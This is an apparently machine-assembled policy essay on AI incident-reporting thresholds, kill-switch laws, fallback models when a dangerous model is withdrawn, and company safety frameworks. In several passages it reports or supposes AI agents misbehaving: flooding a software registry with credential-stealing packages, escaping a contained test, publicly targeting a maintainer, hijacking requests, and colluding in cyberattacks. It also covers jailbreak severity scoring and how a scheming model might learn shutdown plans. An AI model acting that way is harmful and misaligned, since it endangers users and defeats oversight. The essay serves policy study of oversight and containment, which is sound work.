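The EU AI Act requires companies to report any "serious incident", which it defines as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A regulator may first learn that a system is dangerous from such a report, but reporting an incident doesn't switch the system off.

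Under the European Commission's draft guidance, an indirect link between an AI system and a harm is enough. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* gives the example of a wrong medical analysis that causes harm only after a clinician acts on it. An overdose from the dosing assistant would therefore count even though a nurse gave it. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

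LawAI's main criticism is that lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems and then reused it for models without adapting it. In the Hugging Face case, the only category that might fit is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, but it did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages. Some of those packages tried to steal users' credentials.

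The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers are unsure how the exemption applies to a model that escapes a contained test and affects real systems.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or injuries | 10 deaths | One death or serious harm to health | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries; any death or injury if it follows from stolen weights or loss of control |
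| Damage | $100 million | Serious harm to property or the environment | More than $1 billion |
| Behavior without harm | Shutdown sabotage, concealment, loss of control | None in the definition itself | Deceiving the developer, if this shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Consequence | Report and possible emergency order | Report | Report |

California's legislature narrowed some of SB 53's categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. LawAI would reverse this by having developers report events they can observe, such as an autonomous cyberattack or unauthorized access to unreleased weights, whether or not harm follows. Developers can establish that an attack took place much more easily than they can judge whether it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

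Lower thresholds make sense for reports, which impose little burden, but are harder to defend for withdrawals. Arnold and Llerena would likewise use broad categories for light reporting duties and narrow ones for more onerous disclosures. Nathaniel Moran, one of the Kill Switch Act's two sponsors, has also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, as well as breaches and safety incidents, within seven days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). Officials could then learn of a danger before it met the definition of a covered incident.

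### Slow harm across millions of users

All of these definitions require an incident, but some harms never produce a distinct one. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined this problem by applying their own criteria to ten cases. They judged whether each case called for international coordination ("escalate"), information sharing or other support ("alert"), or no international response ("discard").

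The first three of their eight criteria are whether AI was a cause, whether the case is in scope, and whether it is on a short list of emergencies, such as loss of developer control, that need no proof of harm. The other five are whether the case shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether the case crosses borders, whether it causes irreversible harm across borders, and whether it was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness.

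Five cases were classified as "escalate", including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code. Two others were classified as "alert", including one in which an AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Three were discarded: an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, a military case that the criteria excluded, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. In that last case, AI might have helped detect the danger but was not part of the cause.

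The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, but less well for harm that accumulates. At its peak, xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour, and each image looked moderately harmful when judged alone. Gomez and colleagues report that OpenAI had also disclosed that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

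They trace such misses in existing laws to four causes. The laws usually require confirmed harm, even where the danger calls for earlier action. The laws also assess incidents one at a time. Some of their thresholds are legal terms, such as an infringement of fundamental rights, that no developer can test against data. And they treat a continuing condition as a single event. Often the company can see a warning sign but not the resulting harm, while people who see the harm cannot access the company's data.

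Ten cases are a small sample, and the researchers tested their own criteria using their own judgment. The severity scores are also puzzling, because the researchers rated both the Grok and ChatGPT cases "escalate" after pooling many small harms, even though neither case reached the required level in any single category. But the diagnosis of existing laws doesn't depend on those scores.

The draft Kill Switch Act also leaves unclear whether separate harms can be added together. If a chatbot contributed to ten suicides over a year, officials might not be allowed to combine them to reach the act's threshold of ten deaths. Somebody would also have to show that the chatbot caused the deaths.

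Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate of a harm, as banks do with fraud losses. Suppose the share of ChatGPT users with these risk factors rose from 0.07 to 0.10 percent in the week after an update. That increase would be more than 200,000 people, far too many to explain by chance, and would be a reason to roll back the update while researchers investigated. The rise might still come from a change in how OpenAI counted, or from more people in distress turning to the chatbot.

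A trigger of this kind also takes the level of harm when monitoring begins as its baseline, so a stable rate will never set it off, even if 500,000 people at risk is already too many. The rule would need an absolute limit as well, and choosing one is as much a political judgment as a statistical one.

### Jailbreaks that have hurt nobody

The forced withdrawal of June 2026 followed a jailbreak report about Anthropic's Fable 5. At the time, governments had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It described an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, in a follow-up post. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below.

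Assessors score a jailbreak on four things:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain it.

They add the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if one output is dangerous enough by itself or no fix will be available soon, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0.

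The post illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would get a high score. The same behavior today scores 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Scoring this way is reasonable for judging what one company's model adds to the danger. But as rival models improve, the same jailbreak could score lower and lower while attackers as a whole become more capable.

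A narrow jailbreak that has harmed nobody would usually score low, and it would not be a covered incident or a serious incident. Updating a filter is normally a better response than withdrawing the model. The dosing assistant is an exception because its jailbreak affects the one task the hospital uses the model for, and a wrong answer can kill. A scale for hacking tools cannot grade this jailbreak, and a medical version that gave much weight to the number of tasks affected would score it too low. The hospital needs a trigger based on what the assistant does on its wards.

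### Ordinary bugs in critical services

Scher included bugs such as an update that makes a model talk nonsense, though many people would not call that model dangerous. An overdose harms a patient just as much if it comes from a bug as if it comes from an attack. The laws fit bugs poorly. Under the Kill Switch Act, a bug would count if it caused enough deaths or damage, but it is hard to describe one as pursuing an unintended goal. In Europe, a disruption of critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible, so an outage that engineers repair in seven hours would probably not qualify unless somebody suffered serious harm.

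Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules for reporting technology failures in finance as a more practical model. These rules use measurable thresholds, such as a failure that affects more than 10 percent of users or lasts more than 24 hours. Waiting 24 hours may be acceptable for a bank's report to its regulator, but it is too long for a hospital ward. Scher noted that the longest tolerable outage ranges from seconds for delicate machinery to much longer for other uses.

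Bugs are probably the easiest faults to catch automatically, because staff can test a system against answers they already know. Every five minutes, the hospital could run ten invented patients with known correct doses through the assistant, and switch the wards to the calculator after two failures in a row. Nurses would stop relying on the wrong doses before anyone had found the cause.

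## What takes over when the system is switched off

The hospital's dose calculator is easy to trust as a substitute because the limits for a blood thinner fit in a small program, and an engineer can check every line. Few AI systems do work that simple, so most fallback rules have to rely on a substitute that is slower, weaker or less independent of the system it replaces. The table compares the main candidates, assuming that someone has prepared the switch to each one.

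| Substitute | Time to switch | What users lose | Dangers it may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Seconds to an hour | Usually little | Flaws from training, the same filters, the same servers |
| Weaker model from the same company | Seconds to an hour | Hard or long tasks | Many of the same flaws, though it can do less harm with them |
| Another company's model | Under a second if automatic, up to an hour if not | Prompts and tools built for the first model | Common misconceptions, sometimes a data center |
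| Narrow program | Almost none if already installed | Everything outside its one task | Wrong input data |
| People | Minutes to hours, depending on who is on duty | Speed and volume | Wrong input data, habits picked up from the AI |

The best evidence on switching times comes from companies that change models during outages. At GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, changing the model behind a feature normally takes 30 to 60 minutes. With a setting that engineers prepared in advance, it takes 2 to 5 minutes, according to GitLab's *AI Gateway* procedure. Assembled, a customer-support software company, cut its average switching time from more than five minutes to a fraction of a second by automating the switch, according to its article *Your LLM provider will go down, but you don’t have to*. Checking prompts on several companies' models added 20 to 30 percent to the time Assembled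 spent developing them. It doesn't have people fully evaluate the backup prompts, because it rarely uses them. That is reasonable for customer support, but a hospital would need to check its backup prompts as carefully as its main ones.

Automatic switching to a backup model is now an ordinary feature. In June 2026, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code gained a setting that lets users name up to three backup models, according to *Claude Code Now Falls Back to a Backup Model*. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* describes a service that tries the next model on a list when a provider is down or refuses a request. Neither feature is triggered by a finding that a model is dangerous, but if a provider turned off a dangerous model, every request to it would fail, and much of this software would switch to its backup as it does in an outage.

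Many of these backups wouldn't help, though, because they run the same model on another service. In GitLab's example, its chat feature moves from Google's cloud to Amazon's, but uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both. The automatic backup that Salesforce built for its AI agents at first covered only OpenAI's models, hosted by OpenAI and Microsoft.

### Whether the substitute has the same flaw

A company's older models often run on the same infrastructure as its newer ones. The outage of September 3, 2026 hit seven Claude models, from Mythos 5.1 back to Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's status page as cited in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026). A customer who had planned to fall back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's own service does for some blocked requests, would have lost both. By Ticong's calculation, ChatGPT and Grok also had problems for 93 minutes during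 the same period. Rival companies also rent computing power from each other. ITPro reported that Anthropic had agreed to take the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data center owned by SpaceX.

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. Pairs from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that rivals will become less useful as backups for one another as they improve.

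Newer studies also found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while the usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

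These numbers probably overstate the problem for fallbacks, because exam writers choose tempting wrong answers and models are likely to pick some of the same ones. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so other models correctly answered about five in six of the questions the best model missed. A different model can therefore be a good fallback when the fault is known, as long as someone tests it for that fault first. None of these studies measured whether the same jailbreak works on two models, or whether both would conceal something from their operators.

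A weaker model may be safer even if it has the same flaw. If a jailbreak for hacking works on both the new model and the old one, attackers gain less from the old one because it is worse at hacking. This doesn't apply to the dosing assistant, since proposing a fatal dose takes no skill. For dosing, a program with fixed limits is safer than any language model.

People are the substitute least likely to share a model's flaws, but they can't always match its volume. If the assistant proposes 60 doses an hour at night and a pharmacist needs four minutes to work one out, the hospital would need four pharmacists to keep up. With one on duty, it could handle 15 doses an hour, and the rule would have to specify which patients come first. There is little good evidence on how well manual fallbacks work in practice. Noqta (2026), an agency's blog, relays the consultancy Thoughtworks's account of an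 AI outage in June, in which some search tools dropped back to matching keywords, some data processing stopped without warning, and teams that had replaced human skills with AI were hit hardest. The account is second-hand, but it makes sense that teams with no one left who could do the work would suffer most.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-4

Scher's forum post describes one fallback in detail. He wrote it before GPT-5 existed, so the model names in it stand for a strong new model and its predecessor.

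1. A company uses GPT-5, through OpenAI's servers, to watch for cyber threats.
2. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch a cyberattack, so the company can't rely on it for defense.
3. OpenAI notifies the customers who use GPT-5 for cyberdefense and immediately routes their requests to GPT-4, with the prompts reformatted to suit the older model.
4. OpenAI makes its jailbreak detection more sensitive, and the company has on-call security experts monitor its systems alongside GPT-4.
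5. GPT-5 comes back once OpenAI has stopped the threat, analyzed it and fixed the cause.

OpenAI and its customers would have settled and tested all of this beforehand.

The third step seems too narrow. Scher has OpenAI move customers who work outside cybersecurity off GPT-5 only if the threat calls for it. But a copy of GPT-5 that answers emails for a travel agency could take part in a cyberattack as easily as one that works for a security team. If OpenAI suspects collusion, it would be safer to move everyone first and then restore GPT-5 for uses that turn out to be harmless, though that would need far more spare capacity.

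The plan also leaves GPT-5's earlier work in place. Before the switch, GPT-5 may have dismissed real alerts or weakened a firewall, and it may still have passwords. The company would have to revoke GPT-5's access and recheck several weeks of its decisions while the company's experts were already making up for a weaker model.

OpenAI has since built something close to the third step. In early 2026, it began using automated monitors to look for suspicious activity by users of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company routes high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity work. Here OpenAI suspects the user, whereas in Scher's example it suspects the model. But the mechanism could serve both purposes, because OpenAI can move requests to a weaker model without the customer doing anything.

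Rerouting can also affect legitimate users. Defenders use the same skills as attackers, and OpenAI warns that security professionals may find their requests rerouted, though they can regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity. A cyberdefense company planning a fallback today would also need that kind of clearance for the older model it switches to, or that model's safeguards might block its defensive work during an emergency.

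The company also needs to know when the switch happens. OpenAI at first showed rerouting only in its request logs and in a test version of one tool. If no one at the company checks these places, nobody will call in the human experts.

### Old models disappear

The simpler reason Scher's plan would fail today is that neither model will be available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set October 23, 2026 as GPT-4's last day on the service businesses use to access its models, and GPT-5 is due to follow on December 11. OpenAI recommends that GPT-5 customers switch to GPT-6.1 Sol. Such recommended replacements are newer models, which makes sense for a planned retirement, but a fallback should be an older one.

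OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models, three months for specialized versions, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It may act faster if safety or legal concerns require it. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview of a specialized cybersecurity model, will close on February 1, 2027 after less than three months' notice. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice, and the hosting company DigitalOcean gives 14 days for some of the models it runs.

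Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 will each have been available for 13 to 16 months when they are retired, judging by the dates in their names. A customer whose fallback is the previous version must therefore find and test a new one about once a year. The military contractor estimated that certifying a replacement takes 12 to 18 months, so its substitute could be retired by the time it was approved.

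Anthropic says it retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, and it acknowledges that retirement has drawbacks, including risks to safety. It has committed to preserving the weights of old models and hopes to make them available again one day. A retired model can be brought back, as OpenAI (2026) did for a time with GPT-4o after users objected. But a hospital ward that needs an answer in the next minute can't wait for someone to load stored weights onto suitable machines and check that the surrounding systems still work.

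In the thread *Deprecation notice* (2026) on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained about the "repeated loss of stable fallback paths". That user mostly preferred how an older model behaved, but the phrase also describes the safety problem well. A fallback rule could bar a provider from retiring any model that a critical service had registered as its substitute until another model had passed the same tests. The provider would have to keep only enough capacity for those services. This isn't far from current practice, since OpenAI already sells some customers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

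### Prompts and tools that still fit

Even when the old model is available, software written for the new one may not work with it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how to retry refused requests on another Claude model. A request must generally be valid for every model on the customer's list, and if one lacks a feature the request uses, the whole request fails at the outset. A software firm that wants a working fallback may therefore have to give up some of the newest model's features or maintain two versions of its prompts and tools.

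Fallback code also goes out of date if nobody updates it. In October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how varied a model's answers are, from the current version of its interface. A program that uses this version and still sends the setting gets an error. Restoring old code carries a risk too. GitLab warns in its procedure that an engineer who redeploys an older copy of the software by mistake may bring back security holes that GitLab had already closed.

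Switching is hardest in the middle of a long task. A model working as an agent builds up notes, partial results and hidden reasoning over hours. Another company's model can't read the first model's encrypted reasoning, according to LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*. Classmethod's *I investigated the fallback model settings (fallbackModel) in Claude Code* explains that while Claude Code is condensing a long conversation, it won't switch to a model that can take in less text at once. These limits are a nuisance during an outage. But if the first model is under suspicion, the substitute is better off without its reasoning, and probably without its notes, which could contain instructions meant to mislead whoever reads them next. The safe course is to restart the task from records the suspect model couldn't change, even though this loses hours of work.

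### Waiting times and spare capacity

How ready a substitute must be depends on how long the service can be down. If the limit is seconds, the substitute has to be running already, like a backup controller in a self-driving car. If it is minutes, the provider can keep an older model loaded on reserved machines. If it is hours, stored weights and a tested procedure for loading them may be enough. The dosing assistant probably needs two substitutes, a calculator on the ward for urgent doses and an older model within the hour for everything else.

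Sorting services this way makes the reserve much cheaper. Suppose a model handles 100,000 requests a minute, and 5,000 of them come from services that can't wait an hour. The provider needs idle machines only for those 5,000. It can serve the other 95,000 by loading the older model onto the machines that the dangerous one was using. The provider can't safely reuse those machines if the model or an intruder may have tampered with them, so it should keep the reserve on separate ones.

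If the fallback system has too little capacity, switching to it causes another outage. On July 14, 2026, a change in how OpenAI routed web traffic overloaded a small part of the available capacity, and some ChatGPT users got errors for about 40 minutes. Anthropic warns customers that if the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic's service won't retry a refused request, so the refusal will stand.

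Rivals may not have enough spare capacity either. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* attributes Claude's March 2026 outage to a surge of new users, some of whom had left ChatGPT in protest. When ChatGPT had trouble on September 3, after Claude and Grok had failed, some people blamed a similar rush, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. A forced shutdown of a leading model would send far more people to its competitors within minutes. A hospital that plans to fall back on a rival's model should have a contract that reserves capacity.

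### What hospitals must do for backup power

The hospital generator rules that Scher cites as a precedent are stricter than any AI providers face. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, uses the 2012 edition of a National Fire Protection Association code. Emergency power must come on within 10 seconds of a power cut, with the generator starting cold. Hospitals must also run the generator every month for at least 30 continuous minutes at 30 percent or more of its rated load, according to the Joint Commission's *Generator* page.

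The generator test has to begin with a real or simulated power cut. It doesn't count if staff let the generator warm up before switching the load over, because there is no time for that in a real emergency. Hospitals must also test the automatic switches every month and document the results. The Joint Commission says a hospital that misses the 10-second mark in regular testing needs a process to confirm once a year that it can meet it.

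*Hospital emergency power supply systems*, in Consulting-Specifying Engineer, says officials don't usually accept a generator that relies entirely on fuel from outside the hospital, because the supply might fail in the same emergency. By that standard, an AI fallback that depends on the same provider or data center as the main system would not be acceptable as the only fallback. Joint Commission inspectors also check compliance, and a hospital must pass to keep its accreditation, according to ACHR News.

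A similar rule for the dosing assistant might require the hospital to cut it off without warning once a month and run the wards on the substitute for half an hour. Ticong recommends similar drills for businesses, in which staff should be able to finish the task without asking for new access, rewriting prompts or waiting for an engineer. LiteLLM advises developers to check their fallbacks by triggering a real provider error in a test environment, which resembles the ban on warming up the generator.

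An AI substitute's output is harder to check than a generator's. A generator passes if it delivers power at the right voltage, but a model can answer every request on time and still get the doses wrong. The hospital would have to compare the substitute's answers with known correct ones. Because a drill on real wards exposes patients to a weaker system for half an hour, the hospital could begin with invented patients and move to the wards once the substitute did well on those.

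Unplanned outages already give organizations some practice at working without AI. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by the network-testing company Ookla of user complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Days of severe disruption rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of those 51. Ookla counted a day as severe when complaints about a service exceeded ten times its median for the whole period, so part of the rise may reflect more users. Outages are a poor replacement for drills, because they tend to end before anyone has to work by hand for long.

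Drills may also teach a hostile model what to expect. Scher asked whether developers could build fallback systems in secret, so that a misaligned AI would be unlikely to understand them. A model that reads a company's email and procedures would learn a lot from monthly drills. This doesn't matter if the problem is a bug or a jailbreak, which are the more likely reasons to switch to a fallback. If a model is suspected of scheming, denying it access to the switch and the reserve machines is more practical than hiding the plan from everyone who would have to carry it out.

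### When the last trusted system is too weak

Scher's most difficult question is what to fall back on if something goes wrong after society has relied on possibly misaligned models for five years. By then, the last model that everyone trusts may be many generations old, and going back to it might help very little.

In the earlier cost calculation, switching to a safe substitute that preserved nine-tenths of the service was worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeded 0.02 percent. If the substitute is unchanged five years later but by then preserves only three-tenths of the service, the threshold rises to 0.14 percent. If people have also come to depend on the service more, so that a full outage costs ten times as much, it rises to 1.4 percent. The provider would then need evidence 70 times stronger before it switched.

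One way to avoid a substitute that is too weak to help is to keep replacing it with newer models, which preserves more of the service. But a long record of good behavior is weaker evidence of safety for a model capable enough to hide its intentions. If the pattern that Kim and colleagues found continues, a stronger substitute is also likely to make more of the same mistakes as the main system, so it may be too similar to trust.

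Scher suggested allowing critical infrastructure to use only narrow AI systems that are built to be bad at causing catastrophes. A less drastic rule would let hospitals and power companies use a general model only for work that a narrow program or their own staff could keep going at some minimum level if the model were switched off. These organizations would give up some of the benefits of AI, especially for tasks that no person or simple program can do.

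How quickly a substitute becomes too weak depends on the task. The arithmetic of a blood-thinner dose will be much the same in 2031, so a calculator that works today should still work then if someone updates its limits. In cyberdefense, attackers will have better models every year, so a defensive model that was adequate in 2026 could be nearly useless by 2031, even if it still ran as well as when its owners set it aside.

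## Steps between a warning and a full shutdown

The weaker the substitute, the more disruptive a full switch is, and the more reason a provider has to try a smaller step first. It can slow the model down, block some users or disable one capability while other use continues. O'Brien and colleagues published the first detailed account of such graduated measures in September 2023, six months before Scher's post. At the time, researchers had written a good deal about testing models before release but very little about what a company should do when a model already in use turned out to be dangerous.

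### The range of measures

O'Brien and colleagues took much of their list from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and colleagues on testing models for extreme risks. It has five kinds of measure:

- limits on users, such as blocking particular people or groups, or cutting off everyone except a list of approved customers;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on the prompts a customer can send in an hour or on the number of applications that can use the model;
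- limits on capability, such as filtering dangerous outputs, shortening the text the model can take in at once, or stopping it from setting itself new tasks;
- limits on use, such as banning the model from high-stakes work or cutting it off from the web and other tools;
- shutdown, which for them includes taking the model off the market, cutting the power to its machines, and destroying it.

A provider can combine these steps, and the right choice depends on how the harm happens. O'Brien and colleagues suggest output filters against designs for biological weapons, where one answer may be enough to cause harm, and frequency limits against disinformation, which does harm through volume. Slowing down the dosing assistant would not address its jailbreak, since a single overdose can kill. A filter that rejected any dose above the maximum would remove most of the danger.

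Some of the milder measures are less effective than they seem. A provider can identify its paying customers but often not the people who use those customers' products, so it could block the firm that built the dosing assistant more easily than one malicious user on a ward. Training a model to refuse a request doesn't remove the underlying ability, and a new jailbreak may make it accessible again. All the measures depend on the provider controlling access, which is why O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models.

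### From preparation to recovery

Besides the list, they adapted a process from a US government guide to handling computer security incidents, with four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery.

In the preparation stage, a company works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds, agrees on fallbacks with its customers and writes down who decides what. One sample threshold is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless one that takes the same skills to design. The company would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for safety-critical users, and move everyone else to the previous generation of the model. O'Brien and colleagues also ask companies to consider giving many people the power to stop a system. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull a cord to pause work, and Amazon lets customer-support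 agents remove a product from sale after reports of defects.

Monitoring has to continue after release because a model can become more dangerous without changing. In one scenario, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send per hour, which lets users build agents that run without interruption. Journalists discover that some of these agents are helping to destabilize a small country's government. A network of other agents is stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, but nobody loses access to the model entirely. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding restrictions.

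Carrying out a fallback plan involves containment, which stops the harm from spreading, and remediation, which fixes the cause. Disabling an account may contain an incident, but not if the account's owner has already passed a pathogen design to others. Remediation takes longer because the company has to change the model or its safeguards and check that the repair hasn't caused new faults. Meanwhile, the company alerts the authorities and any companies with similar models, and contacts customers with safety-critical uses first.

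O'Brien and colleagues want outside testers involved in recovery and an "extremely high bar" for restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. They warn that a contract guaranteeing a minimum level of service could pressure a company to restore a dangerous model early, so contracts should make exceptions for emergencies. Sometimes the response has to extend beyond one company. In the scenario where a model hijacks other customers' requests, its developer keeps older models offline until it knows whether they could do the same, and presses the whole industry to deny internet access to any existing model trained with more than 70 percent of the computing power used to train the hijacking model.

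Later work has developed parts of this scheme. A 2025 RAND report set out detection, escalation and containment measures for a loss of control. OpenAI limits capability by rerouting risky requests to a weaker model, and the AI Kill Switch Act lists its own graduated measures.

### China's four-phase loop

China's government has brought AI into the system it uses for earthquakes and epidemics. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside both, and that April President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. A paper that first appeared in November 2025, as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, explains how this might work. In its current version, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, apply the four phases of China's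 Emergency Response Law to AI:

- prevention and preparedness, in which developers decide what safeguards each level of dangerous capability will require;
- monitoring and early warning, in which they test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, while data centers look for AI systems that are copying themselves;
- response and rescue, in which they restrict or suspend access to a dangerous model, for their own staff as well as the public;
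- recovery and reconstruction, in which they investigate without assigning blame, update their safeguards, and rehearse past incidents.

Lessons from the last phase inform the next round of preparation. The process closely resembles the one in O'Brien and colleagues' paper, but both borrow from general emergency management, so the similarity is little evidence that the sequence suits AI.

Zhang and colleagues add capability thresholds backed by regulation. Many leading AI companies have frontier safety policies, which commit them to specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Chinese companies must already register public-facing AI services and pass a security assessment, though the rules mostly concern content. Zhang and colleagues would make registration depend on having such a policy and on passing tests for catastrophic risks.

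Capability thresholds work well for deciding what a model needs before release, but less well when a safeguard fails afterwards. A jailbreak doesn't make a model more capable than its developer had already judged, so it doesn't cross a threshold. Zhang and colleagues accept that frontier safety policies mainly serve the first two phases. They compare their own focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, which are the closer analogy for a fallback rule.

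China has since partly restricted an AI system that its developer could not recall. In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Officials warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies, but not by other users.

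### What companies promise about released models

OpenAI's commitments are much firmer for new models than for those already in use. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI won't release a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If OpenAI later finds reasonable evidence that the safeguards aren't working, it promises to check the evidence and "review the sufficiency" of the safeguards, but it doesn't promise to withdraw the model if the review finds them insufficient.

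An internal safety group can handle an urgent case quickly, and its chair is supposed to coordinate an "immediate reaction as needed" with the company's leadership. The group tries to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which is a reasonable standard. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The group can't block that decision, but the board can reverse it.

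The framework also covers only harms involving thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would not cover a jailbreak that endangers one patient at a time. The 2025 version shifted priority from safety drills to constant testing of safeguards. Such testing may find more weaknesses, but it doesn't give staff practice in taking a model out of service.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and Europe. Under the framework, response teams investigate incidents and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain" them. The company also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold. These conditions resemble a list of triggers, but for models under EU law, the stated consequence is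 a new risk assessment and an updated report. OpenAI could turn the list into a fallback rule by attaching a measure to each condition.

California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, as Zhang and colleagues note. But a regulator would find it hard to show that a company had broken a vague promise, such as one to act "if necessary".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026. The July 8 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying development and deployment only for models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Even then, the commitment applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors or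 strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. In other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment".

Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then decide what to do. No particular finding requires them to withdraw a model, and it isn't clear whether "pausing deployment" means withdrawing a released model or only holding back the next one.

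Anthropic says it made the change because one company can't make the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do useful safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice, but warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's argument is much stronger against a long halt in development than against a two-week withdrawal of one faulty model, which would barely affect its position in the field. A better objection to a brief withdrawal is that attackers may switch to a rival's model.

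Other promises also leave out the steps between a warning and a full shutdown. In its February 2025 policy, Google DeepMind committed to sharing information with governments when a model reached a critical capability level, according to Zhang and colleagues. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised not to "develop or deploy" a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Eight of them had not published a safety framework by December 2025.

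These policies sometimes hold back new models. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Later that month, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became that capable, but Axios reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still under way (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

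The lack of a promise about released models matters because some people count on companies to withdraw them. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats biological and cyber misuse of hosted models as relatively low-stakes because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the company can then take the model down. This reasoning holds only if the company acts on the small cases. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads", but having a better tool doesn't determine when anyone will use it.

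### One model, three strengths of evidence

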